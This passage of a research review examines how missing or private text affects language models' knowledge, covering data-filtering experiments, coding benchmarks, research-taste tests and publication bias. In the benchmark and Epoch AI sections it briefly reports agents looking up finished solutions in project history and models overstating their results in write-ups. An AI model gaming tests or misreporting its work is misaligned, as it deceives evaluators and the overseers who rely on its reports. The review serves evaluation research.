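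The second model did much worse than the first on facts that had been well documented, but only slightly worse on rare facts. The drop on rare facts was small because the first model had answered few of those questions correctly, so the result doesn't contradict the worry about scarce expertise. Accuracy on common facts fell further because the team deleted every copy of them. When a few sites close or block crawlers, other copies of a common fact usually remain.

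Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That now looks too pessimistic for some kinds of knowledge, since a 2024 model scored 96% on hospital shorthand, including terms with almost no public explanations. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, reports persistent failures on rare and specialist knowledge. Both can be true if recent models still need a handful of documents to learn what took older models hundreds. In that case, moving the last few public explanations of a problem into private chat would matter more for a strong model than it did for the one in this experiment, because the strong model learns more from each document.

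Another public corpus probably wouldn't fill the gap. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that supported each trivia answer in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. A fact that is rare in one corpus is therefore usually rare in the others, even though different teams collected the corpora in different ways.

### Removing whole kinds of source

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of two corpora. One, the Pile, combines 22 labeled sources, including books, research papers, code, legal texts and online forums. The team removed different kinds of sources and compared the resulting models on 30 sets of questions from many fields.

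Books and varied web pages helped most, often more than text from the test's own field. The best models used every source, including ones with no obvious connection to the test. This suggests that broad public text can make up for some missing specialist text. But the team fine-tuned each model on practice questions before testing it, which could have reduced any gap left by the missing text. Many of the tests also supply a passage that contains the answer, so they measure reading comprehension as much as knowledge, and a model could do well on them without knowing specialist details such as which fix makes an outage worse.

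When the team removed pages that a quality filter had scored poorly, the models did better on most tests despite having less data. The filter gave higher scores to text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Like Olmo 3's filter, it might reject terse exchanges between engineers, and the tests would probably not show what the model had lost.

Longpre and colleagues also varied the year the web text was collected. Models did worse on tests from earlier or later years than their pretraining text, substantial fine-tuning didn't close the gap, and the problem was greater in larger models. Software released since 2022 has few public threads on Stack Overflow. If nothing else documents that software, a developer may not be able to make up the difference with a modest amount of later training.

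Newer studies mostly add forum text to the training data. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) describes a corpus that draws on Stack Overflow, GitHub, research papers and Jira, a system that companies use to track work and bugs. The corpus leaves out comments because they tend to be short and their quality is hard to judge. The omitted comments might well include a one-line warning that a popular fix once took down someone's database. No published experiment seems to remove only forum or question-and-answer text from a corpus and measure what the model loses.

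### Deliberate removal for safety

Some developers have tested filtering training data by subject, instead of by website, so that a model can't help someone cause harm.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text about areas of biology that could be misused. They compiled a list of technical terms from research papers on those areas and removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This deliberately broad filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage, including some harmless science. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text. They repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

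The standard test for this knowledge has four options per question, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on 53 non-biology subjects in MMLU.

Fan and colleagues removed about the same share of their corpus as the biology filter did and found almost no effect on general tests, so the share removed doesn't reliably predict the damage. The biology filter searched the whole corpus and caught copies wherever they appeared, and its developers tested the models on the subject they had removed. General tests alone would have shown no effect from that filter.

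O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. The models were highly resistant to relearning it, even after 10,000 training steps. This is good for a safety filter, but it also means that developers who hope to add missing expertise later may not be able to replace what pretraining lacked with a small amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models still did well on questions when the team supplied a research abstract that contained the answer. A search over a company's files could help in the same way, if someone has written the answer down.

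Removal had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

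The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3. The filtered version, trained without the text and exercises that dealt directly with the subject, gained 47.7 points, or about five sixths as much. But the share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled with filtering, from 9.5% to 19%.

### Why the biology disappeared and the hacking skill didn't

The two cases differ in several ways at once.

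| | Biology filter | Cyberattack filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | Nearly 3 trillion parameters |
| Stages filtered | All of pretraining and a final stage | Later stages only |
| Related material kept | Documents with fewer than two listed terms | General coding tasks |
| What the test required | Recalling facts without help | Exploiting a flaw, given the program's source code and a hint |
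| Result | No better than chance | 81%, down from 90.5% |

The timing of the removal probably explains part of the difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security material from the mid-training data, which comes after the bulk of pretraining, and from the reinforcement learning tasks. Because the company started from K3, whatever that model had already learned about security was still there. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch without the documents they had filtered out.

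The removed knowledge also differs in kind from hacking, which draws heavily on general programming skill. Maier notes that nobody set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability grew as the company trained it on other things. A model can infer how a program might fail from how it manages memory, and can practice on ordinary code during reinforcement learning. But many of the biology questions are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment. General reasoning can't reliably supply those results, and the model had no laboratory in which to run the experiment.

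Differences between the tests widened the gap further. The hacking test gave the model the source code, a hint and three attempts at each task, while the biology test gave it only the question. If O'Brien and colleagues had relied on the version of their test that supplied the abstract, they might have concluded that their filter barely worked too. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered.

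These and the older experiments suggest that a model loses little when other pages repeat the missing knowledge or when it can infer that knowledge from the remaining text. It loses more when the knowledge is specialized and every copy is removed, provided the model could learn it to begin with. The retraining on trivia showed that rarity alone is a poor predictor of the loss.

In the example of the dropped database connections, a good model could probably infer the diagnosis, much as Kimi K3.1 Pro could find software flaws, but it would have to read a particular vendor's idle limit somewhere. It might also work out that the obvious fix, allowing more connections, could overload the database, but it couldn't infer how often that had happened to other teams.

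### An experiment that would test the claim

These experiments removed text by website, by the people and places a document mentions, by kind of source or by subject. None removed text according to whether it reported success or failure. They measured what models got right, but not whether the models became overconfident about the knowledge they had lost. The theory that private channels make models too optimistic has therefore not been tested directly.

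Researchers could run this kind of experiment with public forum posts about software repairs. They would train one model after deleting four in five of the posts that report a failed fix, and a second after deleting the same number of posts at random. Both models would then estimate how often each repair works, and the researchers would compare the estimates with a company's complete log of attempts. If selectively losing reports of failure skews what models learn, the first model should expect too many successes, while the second should be about as well calibrated as a model trained on all the posts. Similar estimates from the two models would suggest that they can learn about failure from manuals, code and the failures that people still report.

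The filtering would take little computing. O'Brien and colleagues' more elaborate filter, which adds a trained classifier to the list of terms, used less than 1% of the computing that went into training their model. Building a filter that reliably recognizes a failed fix would be harder, since engineers describe failure in many ways, and getting a complete log would be harder still. The experiment would also be limited to failures that people were willing to post in public. If engineers write more frankly in closed channels, those franker accounts were never in the corpus, so an experiment that deletes text can't measure their value.

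## Tests on work and questions the web barely covers

Researchers can also test finished models on work that was never on the public web. This needs no retraining and covers private material that deletion experiments can't. But private work differs from public work in many other ways, so a low score could have several causes.

### Startups' private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a programming test with 731 tasks from 11 public code repositories and 276 from 18 codebases that Scale AI, a data company, bought from startups. Each task is based on a bug fix or new feature in one of these codebases. The model gets the code from just before the change and a description of the change, and has to write the new code. It succeeds if tests for the change now pass and the older tests still do. The original engineers' solutions average 107 lines across four files.

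| Model | Scores from | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Launch, 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Launch, 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | Launch, 2025 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | September 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | September 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
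| Muse Spark 1.1 | September 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

The launch scores are from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page and the paper. The later scores are from *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) by Morph, a company that sells coding tools, and were copied from both of Scale's leaderboards. Developers report higher public scores with their own software, up to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but they report no private scores for comparison.

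Some published pairs of scores aren't comparable. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones, but apparently under different limits. GPT-5's public score rose from 23.1% to 41.8% on Scale's current leaderboard, where most models can take 250 steps instead of 50.

Every model in the table did worse on private code. Missing discussion could be one reason, since a startup's engineers probably explained their design to one another in chats that no model has read. But the test's task descriptions include much of what those chats would have contained. Experts rewrote each description, added missing information and listed the required behavior, so that a model could solve the task without asking anyone.

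Differences between codebases could explain much of the gap. Scale Labs found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some public repositories, while some models solved more than half from others. Suppose success rates vary between codebases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average success rates for random samples of 11 and 18 codebases would then differ by more than 11 points about one time in twenty, even if private code were no harder than public code. Only GPT-5.4's gap is larger than that. All seven models did worse on the private code, but this adds little evidence because they all worked on the same codebases.

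The programming language matters too. Models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where some solved almost nothing. If the startups used more JavaScript than the open-source projects did, private scores would be lower for that reason alone.

### Public code that models remember

Models may also score well on public tasks because they have seen the code before. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* using SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark built from popular public projects. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect.

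To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to read, Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks didn't fall, though the models needed more steps. Familiarity with public code can therefore raise a score by about as much as the gaps in the SWE-Bench Pro table. SWE-Bench Pro's designers tried to prevent this by choosing public code under licenses that discourage commercial use in training, but a license keeps code out of training data less reliably than a login requirement does.

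Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision found 27.4%, and experienced engineers found 34.1%. Many tests required details missing from the description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test required two.

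OpenAI attributes such faults partly to the way open-source projects work. Maintainers and contributors settle the details in long exchanges, and the finished code reflects decisions that the task description may leave out. An earlier audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable and criticized them for testing whether a model could guess what maintainers wanted or had memorized the cases.

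A model that remembers the code can pass such a task anyway. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found that on the older benchmark, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass underspecified tests. The best public score on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's audit was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch a wrong answer, but the reviewers named that as the main fault in only 4.1% to 9.4% of all tasks. The model probably passed some of the others by remembering the code or correctly guessing the project's conventions.

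Models can't rely on memory to solve tasks on private code, so underspecified tasks could create a gap between the public and private sets even if models knew everything an engineer would have learned from discussion. OpenAI audited only the public tasks, so the share of private tasks that are broken is unknown.

The agent software may also have inflated recent scores. Morph cites a user's report from March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the finished solution in the project's stored history in 21 of 100 tasks. It was running in the same software used for the four later rows of the table. The maintainers closed the issue within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version produced its scores.

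A cleaner experiment would test models on the same private tasks twice, once with the startup's own discussion of the change and once without it. The code, language and difficulty would stay the same, so any improvement would come from the discussion. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't make this comparison, and its public-private gap is weak evidence about the effect of missing discussion.

### Whether models judge research as experts do

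Norms are hard to find by searching a corpus, but researchers can check whether a model's judgments match those of a group of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research, where no automatic test can grade a proposal.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after the discussion. The other discussion pair provided an independent check, and their scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

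Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

One explanation is that safety researchers develop this judgment in conversations that models never read, as Collins and Thorne argue physicists do. The researchers' disagreements give this some support. Baig and colleagues analyzed the recorded discussions and found that the most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about what would work, such as how well a technique would generalize. People form such expectations partly by trying things and hearing what failed for others.

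But some of the models' errors can be explained without missing knowledge. Each proposal answered a question, and the models focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals in a pair also changed some models' average probabilities by up to 25 points.

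Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so it already had some relevant knowledge that it didn't use at lower effort. Showing models examples of expert preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5, and models often used the examples for crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. If the models had lacked only a description of expert taste, the examples should have helped more consistently.

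It is also unclear how much shared taste there was to learn. Before discussion, experts agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. It reached 68% only among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and 77% when the pairs were also limited to those with large differences in score. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 couldn't search the web. The result therefore compares quick human judgments with quick model judgments.

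### Optimism about untested ideas

Machine-learning research offers larger tests of the same skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

Experts who reviewed the models' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which rated the proposals lower, especially on their expected chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models did not seem to have found good ideas that humans overlooked. We might expect this if published papers show which subjects a field works on while researchers learn in private which approaches keep failing. But a model trained on accounts of every failure would produce the same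 result if it weighed them badly.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had models propose experiments based on seven recent papers, predict which would succeed, and rank them. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' predictions were better than a base rate, but their rankings were not clearly better than picking the experiment they had written first. A model that can produce many worthwhile experiments may still be poor at choosing among them.

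In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and labeled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to the abstract, models that judged the proposals showed a persistent optimism bias.

The theory of missing failure reports predicts too much optimism, since journals and conferences mostly print what worked. But ICLR is a poor example of a closed record because it publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers. Developers can train on thousands of pages of experts explaining why a method is unsound. The missing text would have to be something else, such as the failed attempts that researchers never submitted. Training that rewards encouraging answers would also make a model too optimistic, even if no text were missing.

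### A method the models had not read about

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the missing knowledge was a single published paper. Agents had to invent a technique that improved a model's training as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method was public by early 2026, but the models in the main test had never seen the paper describing it.

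The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the technique did better but didn't fully match it.

The difference between the newer and older models may reflect general research ability as well as knowledge of the paper. A fairer comparison would give the paper to the older models and run them again. The newer models still fell short, which suggests that knowing about a method isn't enough to make it work. They may have lacked practical know-how that papers leave out, and some of the shortfall may be poor execution.

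The AI company Prime Intellect ran a related experiment in which agents without internet access tried to improve a training method. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones in the literature. The models recalled and combined published techniques, but some did this much better than others because they chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. If public text alone set the limit, models trained on similar text should have had more similar results.

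### Standards that are hard to put into words

A private archive can help a model learn a norm only if the norm can be learned from text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well about 1,200 concepts pass from one model to another.

For example, one model gets an instruction such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of jokes. A second model gets the jokes and labels but not the instruction, and writes an instruction that would produce those labels. Each instruction is then used to label new jokes. If the two sets of new labels agree, the second model has recovered the concept from the original labels. The team first searched for the best wording of each concept, then measured how agreement changed with more capable models and extrapolated the trend.

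Models did well on concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as a surprise ending. Stronger models might do well on those that depend on a whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent. For a third group, performance leveled off too low as models got stronger. These concepts, such as "comic voice", tended to involve identity and awareness of social groups. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement with one another on 76% of these concepts.

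So people can share a standard that current models fail to convey in words. The team hoped examples would convey what definitions could not, but found only limited evidence that they did. If the same is true of professional norms, an archive of engineers' messages might not be enough to teach a model what engineers consider careless.

That condition may well not hold, because comic voice isn't a professional standard and many norms at work are easy to state, such as testing a change on a copy of the database first. Spangher and colleagues stress that the limits depend on the models involved. The study shows that shared standards can be hard for models to learn from text, but not that models lack them because experts discuss them in private.

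### Tests that specialists wrote to defeat a search engine

Some tests give a very different impression of what models have missed. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Götting and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to write questions about practical laboratory problems that would be hard to answer by searching. Other experts reviewed the 322 questions. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

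GPQA, an earlier test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry by Rein and colleagues (2023), has a similar design. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% despite having web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%. A year later, OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on the hardest part, compared with 70% for the experts OpenAI recruited.

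These results are strong evidence against the claim that models miss most practical expertise. If specialists kept the important know-how in private channels, they should have had an advantage on questions written by their own colleagues, but they had none, even in a laboratory science that takes a lot of hands-on skill.

The explanation may be that a fact can be on the web but hard to find. A search engine returns a few pages at a time, while a model has been trained on thousands of papers, manuals and theses, and can combine a remark in one with a result in another. A specialist may know one part of the subject very well and have forgotten much of the rest. Developers also keep most of their training data secret, and some pay experts to write new material, so the models' knowledge may not all come from the public web.

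The format limits what these tests can show about private discussion. A question needs an answer that other experts accept, which excludes matters that specialists dispute and facts that only one laboratory knows. A specialist also has to put the knowledge into words to write the question. In the example of the lost database connections, a test could include a question about the diagnosis, but probably not one about how often allowing more connections made an outage worse, because nobody has compiled the answer.

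Models do best on tests of expertise, but high scores on those tests don't show how much the models know about failures or norms. SWE-Bench Pro and TASTE don't measure that knowledge well either.

### Obscure facts and confident guesses

Missing text does less harm if a model can detect gaps in its training. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tested models on 14,000 facts and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models did much worse on obscure subjects, and larger models improved mainly on popular ones. Searching for relevant text helped most with obscure subjects, where small models with search could beat much larger models without it.

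That study is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest models were versions of GPT-3, and a 2024 model could interpret hospital shorthand that almost no public page explains. But the study showed that larger models don't improve evenly, and that looking up a fact can make up for a model not having memorized it.

The newer AA-Omniscience (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also measures whether models decline to answer. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100.

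Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored 13. It got about 53% of the questions right, well ahead of its rivals, but was no better than they were at declining questions it couldn't answer. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 88% wrongly instead of declining. Overall, it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

Models from three different companies led in the six fields. We might expect this if each company's choice of training data and methods matters as well as what is on the public web. But the results only rank models within each field and don't compare the fields with each other. To find out whether a lack of public text about a topic causes overconfidence, Artificial Analysis would need to compare the error rate on each topic with the amount of public text about it.

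Reported error rates have fallen since. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in an early version of its September 2026 launch announcement, then changed it to 2%. OpenAI also changed the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and said the changes gave its best estimate of the available models' performance. These figures suggest rapid improvement, but a model with a low overall error rate can still fail often on the few questions about specialist work.

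### Whether models know where the record is thin

Alongside Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination, OpenAI published a comparison of two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models answered about the same number of questions correctly but otherwise behaved very differently.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
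| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model declined about half the questions, yet its accuracy was only two points lower. If it had declined at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen to about 12%. It evidently declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, so it could partly predict where it would fail. Its training encouraged it to decline in those cases, while o4-mini's apparently encouraged it to guess.

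In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced one way Claude 3.5 Haiku can make up an answer. By default, the model said that it couldn't answer. When a question contained a familiar name, activity associated with familiar subjects suppressed that default. This led to errors when the model had learned the name but not the fact requested. For example, when asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, it named one he hadn't written.

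This matters for professional questions because they often concern obscure details of familiar subjects. Every model's training data covers popular databases, but the idle limit on one vendor's equipment may appear on a single page or none. A model that relies on recognizing the name would be least cautious where practitioners keep the details to themselves.

Some recent models can notice that a source is inadequate when they have something to check it against. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent estimates a material's thermal properties using a simulator that may leave out real physics. The agent can run four experiments of its own and must give 95% intervals for its estimates. When the simulator left out physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

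The experiments gave those agents a chance to catch the simulator's mistakes. A model that answers from memory has no such check, so its answers may not correct for public posts leaving out most failures of a familiar technique. None of the tests above measures this error, because none compares a model's estimate of how often something fails in practice with a complete record.

### Supplying what was missing

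A model can score poorly because its training data lacked the relevant text or because its judgment is weak, and giving it the missing information often helps show which. Mallen and colleagues' models did better on obscure facts when they could look them up, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models recovered on biology questions when given the relevant abstract. Missing text is the best explanation for these failures. It probably also explains part of the poor results on Epoch AI's test, although the improvement there came with a change of model.

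The TASTE result fits this explanation less well. Examples of expert judgment helped inconsistently, while hiding a distracting question and allowing more time to reason both raised scores. Weak judgment explains these results better, and probably also explains the poor ranking of experiments in rTaste. The cause of the optimism in SoundnessBench is less clear, but the public reviews make a simple shortage of expert criticism unlikely. Wrong answers on SimpleQA result largely from training, since a model with no more knowledge made about a third as many errors by declining to guess.

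Nobody has tried the equivalent for startups' code by adding the engineers' own discussion to the task, so the cause of that gap is still unknown. Nobody has tested models on practical failure rates either. That test would need an answer key from people who recorded failures as carefully as successes. Such records exist in fields where failure is dangerous enough that someone has to report it.

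## Records of failure: who can read them and what models lack

To measure how much failure a public record leaves out, researchers need a list of everything that people tried. Social science has such a list from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US program. It runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review, so there is a record of every experiment, published or not.

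*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what became of 221 of these experiments. Researchers had published about half of them, according to EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014). They had published about 60% of the experiments with strong results but only 20% of those with null results, where the expected effect didn't appear. This tendency for a study's result to affect whether it gets published is called publication bias.

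In the repair example, practitioners posted failures at a fifth of the rate of successes. Here, null results are published at about a third of the rate of strong ones. If half of all experiments gave strong results and half gave null ones, only about a quarter of the published experiments would have null results.

Most of the missing studies never reached a journal. Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results, and were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one. An archive of private messages can't contain these unwritten papers, though it might contain a remark that the experiment hadn't worked. The proposal and the data would probably be more useful.

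*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology that suggests an even larger gap. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. If both groups tested equally promising ideas and researchers published every positive result, they published about one in thirty null results. The true share of null results published is probably higher, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and some standard papers reach a positive result only because researchers tried several analyses.

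Published successes can be misleading too. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* reports that an international team repeated 164 published social science studies and only about half of the findings held up, often with weaker effects. Journals therefore give a model too few failures to learn from and some successes that weren't real.

### Failed reactions in chemistry

In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on old laboratory notebooks that recorded both failed and successful attempts to grow crystals. The model predicted which conditions would work, and the researchers tested its suggestions with ingredients it hadn't seen. Its suggestions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose by intuition. This doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because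 the study didn't compare the model with one trained without them.

Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) tested that more directly in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*. They took complete sets of reactions and imitated how chemists select and report their results. Predictions got worse when the poor results were missing. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes a similar simulation, in which adding artificial failures to the biased data significantly improved the predictions. Part of the damage can therefore be repaired without finding the real failures.

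*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) describes the one of these experiments that comes closest to a language model. Its model uses the same kind of network as a chatbot, but reads and writes chemical formulas. It was first trained on reactions from US patents, which are mostly successes. The team then trained it further in two ways, by fine-tuning it on successful reactions only and by reinforcement learning, which also used failures by rewarding predictions that a second model rated likely to succeed.

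| Further training | Successful reactions predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 22 successes, fine-tuning | 54.9% |
| 22 successes and 748 failures, reinforcement learning | 58.6% |
| 220 successes, fine-tuning | 68.5% |
| 220 successes and 748 failures, reinforcement learning | 63.2% |

The failures helped when successes were scarce, but 198 additional successes helped far more than 748 failures. With plenty of successes, the method that used failures did worse. The training method changed along with the data, so the table doesn't isolate the value of the failures. A second test on real screening experiments gave smaller gains, of one to three percentage points.

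More published text doesn't necessarily help either. Beker and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, trained models on more than 10,000 published examples of one common reaction and asked them to choose the best solvent and base. The models did no better than a rule that always picked whatever chemists had reported most often. Beker and colleagues suggest that chemists' habits, the availability of supplies and the lack of failed reactions in the literature may all contribute to this result.

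These models learned from tables of reactions or chemical formulas. A general language model also learns from textbooks, safety sheets and arguments about why a reaction fails, so it may need fewer examples of failure. But neither kind of model can use recorded successes alone to distinguish a reliable solvent from one whose failures chemists left out.

### Whether language models expect too much success

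If missing records of failure bias language models, the models should overestimate how often things work. Lee proposes testing this on clinical trials by giving models the information available at the start of each trial and asking them to estimate its chance of success, but hasn't run the experiment.

In a similar test, Fezzi (*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, 2026) asked four recent models to estimate the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The models were too pessimistic, because their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71% and 75% of the trials finished. Many of the models also recognized the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact registry number for 69% of them from a description of the design alone. Of the trials that the models remembered as having stopped early, between 30% and 53% had finished.

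This is evidence against a general bias toward success, but a trial can be completed and still show that the drug doesn't work. Poor results were the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the wider dataset. The prompts behind those averages also included the number of patients enrolled, which partly reveals whether a trial stopped early. And the public registry lists stopped trials alongside completed ones, so models could have learned about failures in this field from public records.

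*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were too pessimistic. The team showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the results of related experiments, and both underestimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene. However, half the hypotheses in the test were true by design. Most genes probably don't respond to any given drug, so a low starting estimate may be sensible outside the test. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration.

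In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to a program would affect its score. The models that proposed the changes were told to make half of them improve the score and half worsen it. Overall, the predictions did not lean toward improvement. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time.

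Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated the size of the changes, including harmful ones. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of two standard deviations went with a predicted change of about 1.2. Some underestimation is appropriate, because an uncertain forecaster should make cautious predictions. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope of predicted against actual change would equal the share of variation explained. Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too bold, because its slope was 0.61 and it explained only 49% of the variation. Each predicted change of one standard deviation went with an actual change of about 0.8.

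Other results do fit the theory. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published experiments with language models in place of the participants. In an earlier version with 154 experiments, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where people had shown none. Publication bias could explain this, since psychology journals contain few null results. But simulated participants may give more uniform answers than people do, which would make even tiny differences statistically significant.

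Models also rarely suggest that an expected effect is absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from scientists' papers. The scientists had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

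Bao and colleagues suggest unpublished failures as one possible reason that models propose few null hypotheses. The later training that makes chatbots agreeable could be another, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more. A simpler explanation is that a model asked for a few hypotheses tends to give common kinds and will seldom include a kind that appears in fewer than one paper in a hundred. The scientists may also have seen early results that the models hadn't.

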